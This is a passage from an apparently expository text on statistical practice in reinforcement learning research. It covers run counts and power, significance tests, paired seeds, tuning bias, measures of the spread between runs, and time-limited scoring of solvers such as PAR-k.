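*Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) reports an earlier version of the experiment, which tested whether a researcher could make a rival algorithm look worse, or a new one look better, by changing only the seeds. This was possible with TRPO and with DDPG, another common algorithm. The paper also mentions that several well-known code collections included a routine for finding the best seed.

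*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) shows that five runs each can make two copies of the same algorithm look significantly different. It compares two sets of five runs of the same DDPG code on HalfCheetah, at first presenting them as different algorithms, "Algo1" and "Algo2". The confidence intervals hardly overlap, a t-test gives p = 0.031, and a bootstrap interval for the difference runs from 259 to 1,564.

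They also measured how often this happens by repeatedly drawing two groups at random from 42 runs of DDPG and testing for a difference between them. With five runs per group, the bootstrap test found a difference about 10% of the time, twice the intended rate, and the t-test found one somewhat more than 5% of the time.

### False positives, power and effect size

A comparison can produce a false positive, which is a reported difference between equally good methods, or a false negative, which is a real difference that the test misses. The significance level, usually 5%, is the rate of false positives that the test is supposed to allow. Power is the probability that the test detects a real difference, and by convention researchers aim for 80%.

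Power depends on the effect size, which is the true difference between the two methods' average scores. Statisticians often divide this difference by the standard deviation of the runs, because a difference of 5 points is easy to see when runs vary by 2 points and hard to see when they vary by 20.

Low power makes positive results less trustworthy, as well as causing researchers to miss good ideas. Suppose a field tests 100 ideas, of which 20 are real improvements. At the 5% level, about 4 of the 80 useless ideas will pass. With 80% power, 16 of the real improvements pass too, so a fifth of the published successes are false. With 20% power, only 4 real improvements pass, and half of the published successes are false.

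Underpowered experiments also exaggerate the differences they find. Suppose two methods each have scores with a standard deviation of 0.05, and their true averages differ by 0.03. With five runs each, a t-test gives a significant result in only about 13% of experiments. In about three quarters of those, the measured gain is more than twice the real one.

### How many runs a difference needs

Let each method have $n$ runs, and let the scores of both have the standard deviation $s$. Each average has a standard error of $s/\sqrt{n}$, so the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

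$$\text{SE} = s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}.$$

If the methods are equally good, the observed difference will fall within 1.96 SE of zero 95% of the time. A difference of more than 1.96 SE in either direction is therefore significant at the 5% level.

Now suppose the true difference is $d$. The observed differences scatter around $d$ with the same standard error. For 80% of them to land beyond the threshold, $d$ has to lie 0.84 SE above it, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. So

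$$d = (1.96 + 0.84)\, s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\, s^2}{d^2}.$$

With $s = 0.05$ and unrounded multipliers, the formula gives 15.7 runs for a difference of 0.05, 43.6 for 0.03 and 98.1 for 0.02. A deterministic solver does not vary between runs, so a comparison with one has half the variance and needs half as many runs of the learned method.

| Difference to detect | Runs of each method | Runs if the rival is deterministic |
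|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 16 | 8 |
| 0.03 | 44 | 22 |
| 0.02 | 99 | 50 |

The number of runs needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so halving the difference requires four times as many runs. The figures are slightly too low for a t-test, which estimates $s$ from the same runs and needs one or two more.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, arrives at the same 16, 44 and 99 runs. Post-training is the further training of an existing language model. The $s$ of 0.05, or five percentage points, comes from Verma's own runs. Other projects will have a different spread, so they can use the same formula but will need different numbers of runs. Verma points out that many published gains in this field are about two points, and that hardly anyone runs a hundred seeds.

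Verma warns that the $s$ in the formula has to be the spread between runs with different seeds, not the variation between checkpoints of one run or the uncertainty from a short test set. Verma also warns that $s$ is not fixed. When Verma stored a model's weights in a compressed 4-bit format, the spread between seeds fell to about a third, and the runs needed for the same claim fell from 56 to about 7.

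Nobody knows $s$ before an experiment, so Colas and colleagues suggest estimating it with a pilot study. Theirs compared two versions of DDPG on HalfCheetah, one that explores by adding noise to its actions and one that adds noise to the network's parameters. Five runs of each gave averages of 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. The difference was not significant in a t-test (p = 0.1). They calculated that five runs of each had a 51% chance of missing a true difference of that size, and ten runs a 19% chance. With ten runs of each, the averages were 3,690 and 5,323 and p was 0.0037.

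Those percentages are for a one-sided test, which looks for a gain in one direction only. For the more usual two-sided test, the formula above gives 12 runs. Taking $d$ from the pilot is also risky, because the difference of 1,382 had a standard error of about 745 and so was a very rough estimate of the true difference. On this view, $d$ should be the smallest gain worth having, which the researcher can choose before seeing any scores.

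A small pilot also gives a poor estimate of $s$. Colas and colleagues give the example of a researcher who estimates $s$ as 0.6 from five runs when it is really 1, which can easily happen by chance. To detect a difference of 0.9, the researcher would plan 7 runs instead of 17. Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 runs in the pilot, which is more than most published experiments use, and more runs in the main experiment than the calculation gives.

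The formula also applies to finished work, such as the controller table of Galesloot and colleagues, where multiplying a standard error by $\sqrt{10}$ recovers the standard deviation over the ten repetitions. On DPM, RFPG-S leads GA-U by 0.91 to 0.62, and the spread is so small that ten repetitions were more than enough. Ten are too few to settle the comparisons on Obstacles(8,5), where the scores are 0.84 and 0.81, and Avoid, where they are 1.23 and 1.10. Detecting a true gap as large as the observed one would take about 280 repetitions on Obstacles(8,5) and about 1,600 on Avoid.

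### Which test to use when there are few runs

The formula assumes bell-shaped scores, and reinforcement learning often does not produce them. Researchers can choose between several tests:

- **Welch's t-test** divides the difference between the averages by $\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1 + s_2^2/n_2}$ and compares the result with a t-distribution. Unlike the ordinary t-test, it lets the two methods have different spreads.
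- **The bootstrap test** computes a bootstrap interval for the difference between the two averages and checks whether it excludes zero.
- **The permutation test** shuffles the labels of the two methods many times and checks how often the shuffled difference is as large as the real one.
- **Rank tests**, such as the Mann–Whitney test, replace the scores with their places in a joint ranking, which makes outliers harmless.

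Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, ran these tests on scores with equal true averages (or medians, for the rank tests), so every detected difference was a false positive. They drew the scores from normal, skewed and two-peaked distributions, and from 192 real runs each of SAC and TD3, two algorithms for robot control. They simulated 1,000 comparisons at the 5% level for each combination of test, distribution and number of runs.

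| Test | False positives |
|---|---|
| Welch's t-test | Near 5% in most cases; about 7% for two skewed distributions with different spreads; about 10% for a normal against a skewed one with twice the spread |
| Bootstrap | Far above 5% unless each method has more than 40 runs |
| Permutation | Too high with fewer than 5 runs |
| Rank tests | Above 10% at every number of runs for two-peaked scores with different spreads; very high when only one method's scores are skewed |

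When one method's results were skewed, more runs raised the error rate of the rank tests. This is probably because these tests respond to how often one method's run beats the other's, which is the probability of improvement from the first view. If two distributions have different shapes, one can win more often even when their medians are equal. More runs make the test more likely to detect this difference, which is real but is not a difference in medians. A rank test therefore supports only the claim that one method wins more often.

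In 2018 the authors advised against using the bootstrap test with fewer than 20 runs, and in 2019 they raised that threshold to 50. They recommended Welch's t-test, preferably at a stricter level than 5%. Patterson and colleagues use the bootstrap by default. For one task with five or ten runs, Welch's test is the better choice in the simulations because its errors are smaller, even on scores that break its assumptions. With 50 runs the choice of test makes little difference.

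Patterson and colleagues also tried an interval based on Bernstein's inequality, which makes very few assumptions. This interval did contain the true average in their example of a method that fails one time in twenty, but it was so wide that detecting a difference from another algorithm took as many as 1,000 runs, compared with 30 for the bootstrap.

The tests hardly differed in power. SAC's average on HalfCheetah was 0.93 standard deviations above TD3's, a large difference for the field. Tests on averages needed 10 to 15 runs per algorithm to detect it 80% of the time, and tests on medians needed 15 to 20.

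### Paired seeds

So far the runs of the two methods have been independent. A researcher can reduce the noise by pairing the runs, so that run 1 of each method starts from the same random numbers, run 2 of each from another set, and so on. If the maze in run 1 is hard, both scores drop, and the difficulty cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

How much this helps depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the paired scores. The number of pairs needed is

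$$n = \frac{2\,(1-\rho)\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,s^2}{d^2},$$

so a correlation of 0.5 halves the number of runs and a correlation of zero gains nothing. The analysis has to use the differences. Computing a separate interval for each method throws the benefit away. Patterson and colleagues show two learning curves on Mountain Car, a task in which a car has to rock its way out of a valley, that look almost identical early in training. The curve of the differences gives a much clearer picture of which is ahead.

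Pairing runs of two methods requires separate random number generators for the agent and the environment, as well as the same seed for both methods. If the agent and environment share a generator, a larger network draws more random numbers for its initial weights. The program then picks the starting position from a later point in the random sequence, so the two agents start in different places.

Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, paired 50 seeds in this way. Their method learns a policy while working out which sequence of past events has changed how the environment behaves. In one of their two tasks, an agent has to visit gene sites in a certain order before a patient can recover. To find out how much an agent loses by having to discover the order, they compared their agent with one that could track the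 correct sequence from the start. For a given seed, every method started from the same generator state. Methods with a neural network drew their initial weights from a separate stream.

The two agents ended with average returns of 83.6 and 83.7. The mean of the 50 differences was −0.1, with a bootstrap interval from −0.3 to +0.1. On the second task, controlling traffic lights, the difference was also −0.1, with an interval from −0.4 to +0.2. So if discovering the sequence lowers the final return, the loss is less than half a point.

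Pairing the runs added little precision. It gave intervals of ±0.2 on the first task and ±0.3 on the second, while treating the runs as independent would have given about ±0.2 and ±0.4. Two agents that choose different actions soon meet different situations even when they draw the same random numbers, so their scores become less correlated. Most of the precision came from the 50 runs and the small spread between them.

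Pairing may suit planning under uncertainty better. When each repetition draws a random subset of models, as in the comparison by Galesloot and colleagues, some subsets are more informative than others for every method. Analysing the differences between methods within each subset would remove that part of the noise and could make the 1,600 repetitions on Avoid unnecessary.

### Many comparisons at once

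A 5% false positive rate applies to one test. If none of the differences is real, a paper that compares its method with five others has up to a 23% chance of at least one false positive, and a paper with 20 independent comparisons has a 64% chance.

The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. With five comparisons, the level for each test falls from 5% to 1%, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.58, and the number of runs needed to detect a difference of 0.05 rises from 16 to 24. With a hundred comparisons, it rises to 38. The number of runs grows slowly with the number of comparisons, but most authors who struggle to complete 16 will still find the extra runs a burden.

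Patterson and colleagues prefer fewer comparisons. To test a new way of replaying past experience, for example, they suggest adding it to DQN and A3C and comparing each modified algorithm with its original version. The modified DQN need not be compared with the original A3C, because the two differ in many other ways. Large tables that compare every algorithm with every other belong in separate benchmark studies, where researchers can plan for the number of runs.

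### Tuning and selection bias

All of these calculations assume that both methods are fixed before any runs are counted. Most learning algorithms have hyperparameters, settings that a person chooses before training, such as the size of the network or of each learning step. These choices can matter more than the algorithm. In Henderson and colleagues' experiments, the algorithm PPO averaged 2,790 on a one-legged hopping robot with one common network size and 61 with another. Three published implementations of TRPO, using the same network on HalfCheetah, averaged 1,939, 834 and 205.

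Patterson and colleagues use the term "fully specified algorithm" for an algorithm together with a value for every hyperparameter. An experiment with a single setting of PPO supports a claim about that setting, but does not show that PPO in general is better or worse than another method.

Researchers usually tune, which means trying many settings and keeping the best. If they report the scores from the same runs that they used for choosing, the result will be too high. Suppose someone tries 100 settings with ten runs each, and all 100 are equally good, with a true average of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Each ten-run average is off by about 0.016, and the highest of the hundred will be around 0.54. In general,

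$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_h \bar G_h\Big] \;\ge\; \max_h \mathbb{E}\big[\bar G_h\big],$$

where $\bar G_h$ is the measured average for setting $h$. The false gain of 0.04 is larger than the difference of 0.03 that took 44 runs to detect, and extra runs for the winning setting do not help if the lucky ones stay in the average. Trying more settings makes the reported score higher still without improving the algorithm.

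The simplest solution has two stages. The researcher picks the best setting with one group of seeds, then runs it again with new seeds and reports only the new runs. This gives an unbiased score for the chosen setting. Patterson and colleagues note that this method wastes the first batch of runs. They also note that the interval around the final score is too narrow if the reader takes it to describe the algorithm at its best, because the first stage may have picked the wrong setting.

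They propose an alternative that takes less computation. It redraws each setting's runs with replacement, computes each setting's average and keeps the highest. Repeating this many times shows how much the best score varies. This accounts for uncertainty about which setting is best, but as they describe it, each redraw uses the same runs to choose a setting and to score it, so the upward bias remains. With the 100 identical settings, this alternative would give about 0.55. The two-stage method is safer for a published comparison.

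Tuning also has to be equally thorough for both methods. At a minimum, each should get the same number of settings. If one algorithm has one hyperparameter and the other has two, six values for the first match a three-by-two grid for the second. With an automatic tuning program, each method should get the same number of iterations, training steps and seeds. Even with equal counts, researchers know their own method far better than its rivals. Patterson and colleagues suggest testing on tasks where the rival's inventors have already tuned it. They would rather give the rival a small advantage than risk claiming too much.

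The original SAC paper compared SAC with DDPG and other algorithms on HalfCheetah, using five runs each. Patterson and colleagues ran SAC 30 times with the published settings and got a lower average and a wider spread. Part of the gap arose because the agent in the code examples acts at random for its first 10,000 steps, which the paper did not mention. Adding these random steps brought the average close to the published one, but the spread was still wider. They matched the published results most closely when they kept only the best 5 of 30 seeds.

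That match does not prove that the original comparison used selected seeds, and five runs can show a narrow spread by chance. It does show how strong the effect of selection is, since the best 5 of 30 runs average about 1.4 standard deviations above the true mean when scores are normally distributed. The later study then tuned DDPG as well. Without the random opening phase, DDPG was competitive with SAC and probably better, whereas the original comparison had put it well behind.

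### The objection to significance tests

Patterson and colleagues share much of Agarwal and colleagues' criticism of significance tests: trivial gains can pass them, and readers misunderstand "not significant". They add that many people read a p-value as the chance that the result is wrong, although the true error rate for a result at p = 0.05 may be as high as 26%. They prefer an interval for the difference because it shows how large the difference is.

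The objection is a good reason to report intervals, but researchers still need to plan the number of runs. Colas and colleagues explain that checking whether an interval for the difference excludes zero is equivalent to testing for significance, so an interval from five runs is as uninformative as a test on five runs. Choosing $d$ in advance also helps researchers identify trivial gains. If a researcher needs a gain of 0.05 and the interval runs from 0.01 to 0.03, the gain is real but too small to matter. If the interval runs from −0.04 to 0.10, the experiment had too few runs to tell. Reporting only "significant" or "not significant" would leave out this information.

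The two views are closer on the number of runs than they first appear. Pooling 26 Atari games averages over 26 times as many runs, so if every game had the same spread, 99 runs per method would come to about four per game. A power analysis can therefore support using a few runs per game for a claim about the average over the benchmark. Real games differ a great deal in spread, which is one reason the first view uses the interquartile mean. But four runs give almost no information about any single game, and many papers discuss results game by game and bold the winner in each row. Each row is then a separate claim and needs its own 99 runs per method.

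## Third view: show the spread between runs, not only the average

The first two views are about estimating an average well. Tanaka and Mahmood object that even a precise average doesn't show how far a single run may land from it, which is what a person who trains an agent once most needs to know. The risk from a bad run is greatest for agents that learn while in use, because the damage happens before anyone can discard the run.

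### A precise average can hide frequent failures

Suppose a method scores 800 in 70% of its runs and 0 in the rest. Over 100 runs, the expected mean is 560 and the expected standard deviation is about 370. The standard error is then 37, and the 95% interval for the mean is about 487 to 633. With 10,000 runs, it would be about 553 to 567. No run scores within either interval, and the next run still has a 30% chance of scoring 0.

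The standard deviation does not shrink as the researcher adds runs, but it misleads here too. The range within one standard deviation of the mean is about 190 to 930, which excludes every failed run. If a share $p$ of runs fail and score 0 and the rest score $v$, the mean is $v(1-p)$ and the standard deviation is $v\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so this range excludes the failures whenever fewer than half of the runs fail.

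Tanaka and Mahmood trained the algorithms PPO and SAC 100 times each on 59 simulated control tasks, 48 from the DeepMind Control Suite and 11 from a set that uses the physics simulator MuJoCo. PPO runs lasted 10 million steps and SAC runs 1 million. The results resembled the example above on pendulum-swingup, where the agent has to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there. About 30% of the PPO runs failed and scored near 0, and the range of one standard deviation around the mean did not include their scores.

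The pair also tested whether each set of 100 scores could have come from a normal distribution, and only about 32% of the sets passed. With 100 runs the test detects even small departures from normality, so not all of the other 68% are as far from normal as the pendulum's scores. Some had one lopsided peak and others had two.

Scores can also form two clusters outside robot control. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), about 40% of ten training runs on the hardest setting scored near 0.09 and the other 60% near 0.80. Such a mixture has a mean of 0.52 and a standard deviation of 0.35, so a range of one standard deviation around the mean stops at 0.17 and again leaves out the failures. The seed alone accounted for at most a tenth of the variance. Much of the rest depended on which batch of training data a run received, so varying only the seed on one batch would probably have shown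 too little spread.

Readers can sometimes spot the problem in a published table, because the range within one standard deviation of the mean includes impossible scores. *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger, 2021) reports a mean of 769 and a standard deviation of 350 for a simulated walker, which puts the top of the range at 1,119 when the highest possible score is 1,000. In the controller comparison by Galesloot and colleagues, GA-U scores 1.10 on Avoid with a standard deviation of 1.36. That range starts below zero, but the score is a ratio of two penalties and cannot be negative.

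### Tolerance intervals

Patterson and colleagues recommend describing the spread with tolerance intervals. Unlike a confidence interval for the mean, a tolerance interval is a range for individual runs. The researcher chooses the share of runs to cover and the confidence level. With a share of 90% and a confidence level of 95%, the researcher can be 95% confident that the interval contains at least 90% of all the runs the method could produce.

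To compute it, the researcher sorts the scores, cuts off an equal share at each end, and then widens the interval to allow for the small number of runs. No assumption about the shape of the distribution is necessary. The widest interval available runs from the worst observed run to the best. The probability that it covers at least a share $\beta$ of all possible runs is

$$1 - \beta^n - n(1-\beta)\beta^{n-1},$$

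where $n$ is the number of runs. This equals the chance that at least two of the $n$ runs belong to some group that makes up a share $1-\beta$ of all runs. Two are needed because the interval has two ends.

For 90% coverage, the formula gives 26% confidence with ten runs and first reaches 95% with 46. With fewer runs, no 90% tolerance interval reaches 95% confidence without further assumptions. Entropic Thoughts' *Wilks’ Tolerance Intervals*, a blog post with code for the calculation, gives 28 runs as an example of too few. With 100 runs the interval has to include 97 of them, and with 10,000 it has to include about 9,050, close to the 9,000 that simple percentiles would give.

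Patterson and colleagues compare the two kinds of interval on DQN runs in Mountain Car. With 50 runs, the confidence interval around the mean is already tight, while the 90% tolerance interval is much wider and would stay wide with more runs.

### The normalised percentile range

Tanaka and Mahmood consider tolerance intervals sound but harder to interpret than they need to be. They propose using the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the runs, divided by the range of possible scores on the task:

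$$\text{IPR-90} = \frac{U^{(95)} - U^{(5)}}{M - m} \times 100\%.$$

Here $U^{(x)}$ is the $x$-th percentile of the run scores, and $M$ and $m$ are the highest and lowest scores on the task. IPR stands for inter-percentile range. In the invented example, the 5th percentile is 0 and the 95th is 800, so the IPR-90 is 80% on a task with scores from 0 to 1,000.

Control Suite scores range from 0 to 1,000 by design. For the MuJoCo tasks, Tanaka and Mahmood normalised returns using the lowest and highest values in their own experiments, so adding an algorithm with a higher best return would change every algorithm's normalised score.

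To find out what a small spread looks like, they trained image-recognition networks 100 times on each of three standard datasets. The largest IPR-90 was 5%, which they adopted as a reasonable level. Both PPO and SAC exceeded it on many control tasks, although SAC generally varied less.

IPR-90 leaves out the best and worst 5% of runs because one odd run could drastically change a range that included them. But a method that fails catastrophically in 4% of its runs can have the same IPR-90 as one that never fails. DQN fails in about one in twenty runs on the navigation task, which is right at the 5% cutoff.

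### Learning curves that no run followed

Most papers plot the mean score at each moment of training, with a shaded band around it. Suppose four runs each jump from 0 to 1,000 in a single step, after one, two, three and four hours respectively. The mean rises to 250, 500, 750 and then 1,000, which looks like steady learning, even though every run only ever scored 0 or 1,000.

Psychologists have long known that an average can hide how individuals learn. *Slow or sudden*, a review of learning research in neuroscience, traces the objection to averaging across animals to Krechevsky in the 1930s and notes that Estes took it up in the 1950s. According to *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, Estes warned that infinitely many different sets of individual curves could produce the same mean curve. For example, if people each discover a rule suddenly but at different times, the group's average rises gradually.

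The same happens with learning agents. Patterson and colleagues trained 1,000 DQN agents on Mountain Car and found a mean final return of about −425, but most agents scored around −450 and a smaller group scored around −250. On pendulum-swingup, Tanaka and Mahmood's mean curve for PPO lay between the successful and failed runs and matched none of them.

Plotting percentiles at each moment instead of the mean only partly solves the problem, because the lower edge of the band may come from one run early in training and from another later. Tanaka and Mahmood therefore rank whole runs by their average return over training. They draw every run's curve faintly and highlight the runs at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, a method they call run-wise percentile highlighting.

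On walker-stand, these plots show PPO runs with returns from about 200 to 900. On a cart-balancing task, the 5th-percentile run shows failures of the algorithm TD-MPC2, while the standard-error band is narrow or barely visible. Patterson and colleagues similarly plotted the median agent on Mountain Car, and its score fluctuated far more from step to step than the mean curve.

Each highlighted curve shows only one run. Another 100 runs would put a different run at the 5th percentile, and its curve might have a different shape, so the dips and jumps in the highlighted 5th-percentile curve may not be typical of bad runs.

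### Why runs fail, and whether a fix carries over

Bjorck and colleagues tried to explain the failures by training an agent that controls simulated robots from camera images. They trained it 40 times on each of five tasks whose results were known to vary between runs. On the walking task, several runs had learned nothing after 500 episodes, and most of these never recovered. The other runs differed little.

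Unlucky initial weights and unlucky early experience did not explain the failures. In a test, pairs of runs started with the same weights and the same initial data, but all other randomness differed. The two scores in a pair were almost uncorrelated.

They traced the cause to the network that chooses actions. Its last step squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and for very large numbers the squashing function is almost flat. Changing the network's weights then hardly changes the action, so training gets almost no signal about how to improve and the agent keeps choosing extreme actions. Unlike most runs, the failed ones did not escape from this state.

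Their simplest fix was to rescale the output of the network's second-to-last layer to a fixed length so the numbers don't grow too large. Combining several fixes cut the average standard deviation across 21 tasks to less than a third of its original value, and the average reward went up.

In their first case study, Tanaka and Mahmood tested this rescaling in PPO and SAC, both alone and with layer normalisation, which also keeps the numbers inside a network in a moderate range. They compared each version's IPR-90 with that of the original algorithm. They also compared the medians, because a change that makes every run fail would narrow the spread too.

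For PPO, the changes either narrowed the spread between runs with little downside or raised the typical score, and using both together helped most clearly. For SAC, the spread mostly stayed the same or grew. The comparison used each algorithm's default hyperparameters, so retuning might have changed the result, but changes that help PPO do not automatically help SAC.

### Ranking algorithms by spread

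The second case study compares PPO and SAC with TD-MPC and TD-MPC2, which learn a model of the task and plan with it. It uses 100 runs on each of the 48 Control Suite tasks. The two planning algorithms trained for only 500,000 steps. The table gives averages over tasks, as percentages of the maximum score.

| | PPO | SAC | TD-MPC | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 28.1 | 26.8 | 39.2 | 40.0 |
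| 5th percentile | 20.6 | 22.2 | 33.7 | 32.6 |
| 95th percentile | 35.1 | 32.6 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| IPR-90 (21 tasks) | 29.3 | 19.9 | 12.0 | 18.2 |

TD-MPC2 has a slightly higher mean than TD-MPC, but TD-MPC's runs vary less and its bad runs are slightly better. Someone who can train only once might reasonably choose TD-MPC, and a table of means would not show why.

The IPR-90 row covers only 21 tasks because Tanaka and Mahmood left out the 27 where at least one algorithm's 95th-percentile run scored below 200 out of 1,000. An algorithm that fails on every run has a small spread and would look reliable. TD-MPC fell below that threshold on 17 of the 48 tasks, so its low spread applies only to tasks it can learn.

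In the third case study, DQN and Rainbow were each trained 100 times on each of five Atari games. The spreads were similar, with an IPR-90 of 17.4% for DQN and 14.3% for Rainbow. Rainbow was far better throughout. Averaged over the games, its 5th-percentile run scored 48.8% of the range, while DQN's 95th-percentile run scored 28.4%. When two methods are this far apart, a few runs are enough to rank them.

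### Earlier measures of reliability

Before the IPR-90 was introduced, Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that confidence intervals do not measure spread. They proposed seven measures, covering variation over time within a run, between runs, and between episodes of one finished policy.

They measured dispersion and risk separately for each of the three. Dispersion is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Risk is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst results, for example the worst 5%. Dispersion can be zero even when some runs score very badly. If 20% of runs score 0 and the rest score 800, both percentiles are 800, but the average of the worst 5% is 0.

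In 30 training runs per task on simulated robots, SAC and TD3 had similar median scores, but SAC was more reliable on every measure taken during training. On Atari, Rainbow had a better median score than IQN, but IQN did better on many of the reliability measures. The Atari data contained only five runs per game, so the worst 5% of runs is the single worst run. Averaging the algorithms' ranks over 60 games offsets some of the noise from having so few runs.

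*Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) adapts these measures to agents that defend computer networks, and notes that a team needs fewer training runs to find its best agents when the spread between runs is low. Spread matters less if users can check each policy before using it, as with a finite-state controller whose value a computer can calculate exactly, because failed runs then only waste computing time. With a 30% failure rate, a user needs 1.4 runs on average to get a good one. Users who cannot safely test a policy beforehand cannot discard the failures this way.

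### What a few runs can show

Rare failures are easy to miss, as with DQN on the navigation task. The chance that none of $n$ runs falls among the worst 5% of all possible runs is $0.95^n$.

| Runs | Chance of seeing none of the worst 5% | Confidence that the worst-to-best range covers 90% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 8% |
| 10 | 60% | 26% |
| 20 | 36% | 61% |
| 30 | 21% | 82% |
| 59 | 5% | 98% |

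The chance first falls below 5% at 59 runs, so this view requires more runs than many power calculations do. The IPR-90 has the same problem. If scores are normally distributed, an IPR-90 from five runs, computed with the usual interpolation between scores, averages only about 63% of the true value. Tanaka and Mahmood acknowledge that accuracy depends on the number of runs, but argue that even with five the percentile range reflects the observed spread better than the standard deviation does. That is true of the five runs themselves, but the percentile range underestimates the spread of future runs, and for bell-shaped scores the standard deviation is a better estimate.

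A standard deviation estimated from a few runs is imprecise. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained a large language model three times. Two runs reached an accuracy near 76%, and the other reached 68.7%. The estimated standard deviation was 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. Three runs can also give similar results by chance. On two *CRAX* tasks, the interval for the mean was narrower with 3 seeds than with 20.

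A paper with five runs can plot all five curves, since there are few enough to read. It can also report any failure, because one failed run proves that failure is possible. Five successes are not enough to call a method reliable, because a method that fails 45% of the time would still succeed five times in a row about 5% of the time.

Five runs can also support a claim about a large difference. If all five runs of one method beat all five of another, luck is an unlikely explanation, because two identical methods would produce this result less than 1% of the time. Detecting a difference in reliability takes far more runs. A researcher would need about 118 runs of each method to detect, with 80% power, a fix that halves the failure rate from 30% to 15%.

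Researchers who test a method on many tasks can pool its failures across them. Five runs on each of 59 tasks give 295 runs, enough for a useful estimate of how often the method fails across the benchmark, provided that they define failure before seeing the scores. The estimate gives little information about any one task, because it combines tasks where the method always fails with tasks where it fails occasionally.

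Researchers should not drop failed runs, however many runs they do. Patterson and colleagues note that animal researchers often exclude animals that perform very badly, because they have identified genes that cause poor performance on particular tasks. Researchers who train agents rarely have such an independent reason to exclude a run, and anyone who uses the algorithm will get failed runs too.

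## Fourth view: score what a method delivers within a time limit

A run may not finish, which leaves no score to average. Researchers who write solvers face this problem all the time, and they treat the time limit as part of the experiment. They give every method the same machine and the same limit, and they count whatever it has produced when time runs out as its result, even if it has produced nothing.

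This view comes from research on satisfiability, planning and probabilistic verification. A satisfiability (SAT) solver decides whether the variables of a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. A planner searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Probabilistic verification tools calculate exact probabilities and expected costs from a model, and the POMDP solver SAYNT comes from that field.

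### The case for a common limit

Solvers' running times are unpredictable: the same solver may take a second on one formula and longer than anyone could wait on another of the same size. Experiments therefore need a time limit, and if authors each choose their own, a method can look better just because it ran for longer.

A limit in seconds also lets us compare very different methods. Reinforcement learning researchers often give each algorithm the same number of steps in the environment, but a solver that works from a model takes no such steps. Both kinds of method take time to run, and the person who needs the policy has to wait for either one.

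The strongest argument for this view is that it counts timeouts as results. If a paper instead leaves out the problems a method could not finish, a method that gives up on every hard problem will have an excellent average.

In competitions, the organisers run every entry themselves. The SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* allows each main-track solver 5,000 seconds and 32 GB of memory per formula, on identical machines. Solvers must also supply a certificate that a separate program can check, so a fast wrong answer earns no credit. For 2026, the organisers asked each main-track team to contribute 20 new formulas, at least ten of which had to be non-trivial for an old solver but solvable by the team's own. New formulas make it harder to tune a solver to the test.

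### Counting solved problems

The simplest score is the number of problems solved within the limit. Inoue, Yasuda and colleagues used it in a contest for programs that count the paths through a network up to a given length, which they describe in *International Competition on Graph Counting Algorithms 2023*. Each of the 11 entries had 600 seconds for each of 150 problems. The winner, TLDC, solved at least 135 and the runner-up, diodrm, at least 131. (The totals are minimums because nobody can check a count without redoing it, so the organisers confirmed an answer only when several solvers agreed on it.)

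This score doesn't require choosing a value for timeouts, but it ignores speed. A solver that answers in one second gets the same credit as one that answers in 599.

The number solved can also change when the same solver runs again. *The QBF Gallery 2023* (Heisinger, Pulina and Seidl, 2026) evaluates solvers for quantified Boolean formulas, which extend SAT with "for all" and "there exists". In one track, 12 solvers ran twice with identical settings. For eleven of them, the number of formulas solved differed by at most one between runs, but DYNQBF solved 70 and then 59. The solver ranked just below it solved 65 each time, so either could come out ahead in a single run.

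### PAR-k: putting a price on a timeout

Penalised average runtime, or PAR-$k$, combines speed and success. It is the mean solving time, with each timeout counted as $k$ times the limit:

$$\text{PAR-}k = \frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_{\text{solved}} t_i + k\,T\,U\Big),$$

where $N$ is the number of problems, $t_i$ the time taken on a solved problem, $T$ the limit and $U$ the number of timeouts. Lower is better.

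Suppose the limit is 100 seconds and there are four problems. Solver A solves three of them in 1 second each and times out on the fourth. Solver B solves all four in 50 seconds each.

| Score | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAR-1 | 25.75 | 50 | A |
| PAR-2 | 50.75 | 50 | B |
| PAR-10 | 250.75 | 50 | B |

Under PAR-2, A's times sum to 3 + 200 = 203 seconds, so its score is 203/4 = 50.75 seconds. B never times out, so its score does not depend on $k$.

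The SAT Competition ranks solvers by PAR-2, which adds up running times and counts each timeout as twice the time limit. With the competition's limit of 5,000 seconds, solving one more formula just before the limit lowers the total by 5,000 seconds. On a set of 400 formulas, a solver would have to be 12.5 seconds faster on every formula to gain as much. PAR-2 therefore mainly rewards solving more formulas, but a solver that solves fewer can still rank higher if it is fast enough.

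No theory justifies counting a failure as exactly twice the time limit. If a person takes over after each failure and needs a day to solve the problem, the right multiplier for a 100-second limit is in the hundreds, but if the user loses only the waiting time, the multiplier is 1.

### When the choice of k matters

Rearranging the formula shows when the multiplier can change a ranking:

$$\text{PAR-}k = \text{PAR-1} + (k-1)\,T\,u,$$

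where $u = U/N$ is the share of problems that timed out. Raising $k$ adds most to the method with the most timeouts. Two methods can therefore swap places only if one has the lower PAR-1 and the other has fewer timeouts. For A and B the swap comes at $k = 1 + 24.25/25 = 1.97$, so the usual choice of 2 only just puts B ahead.

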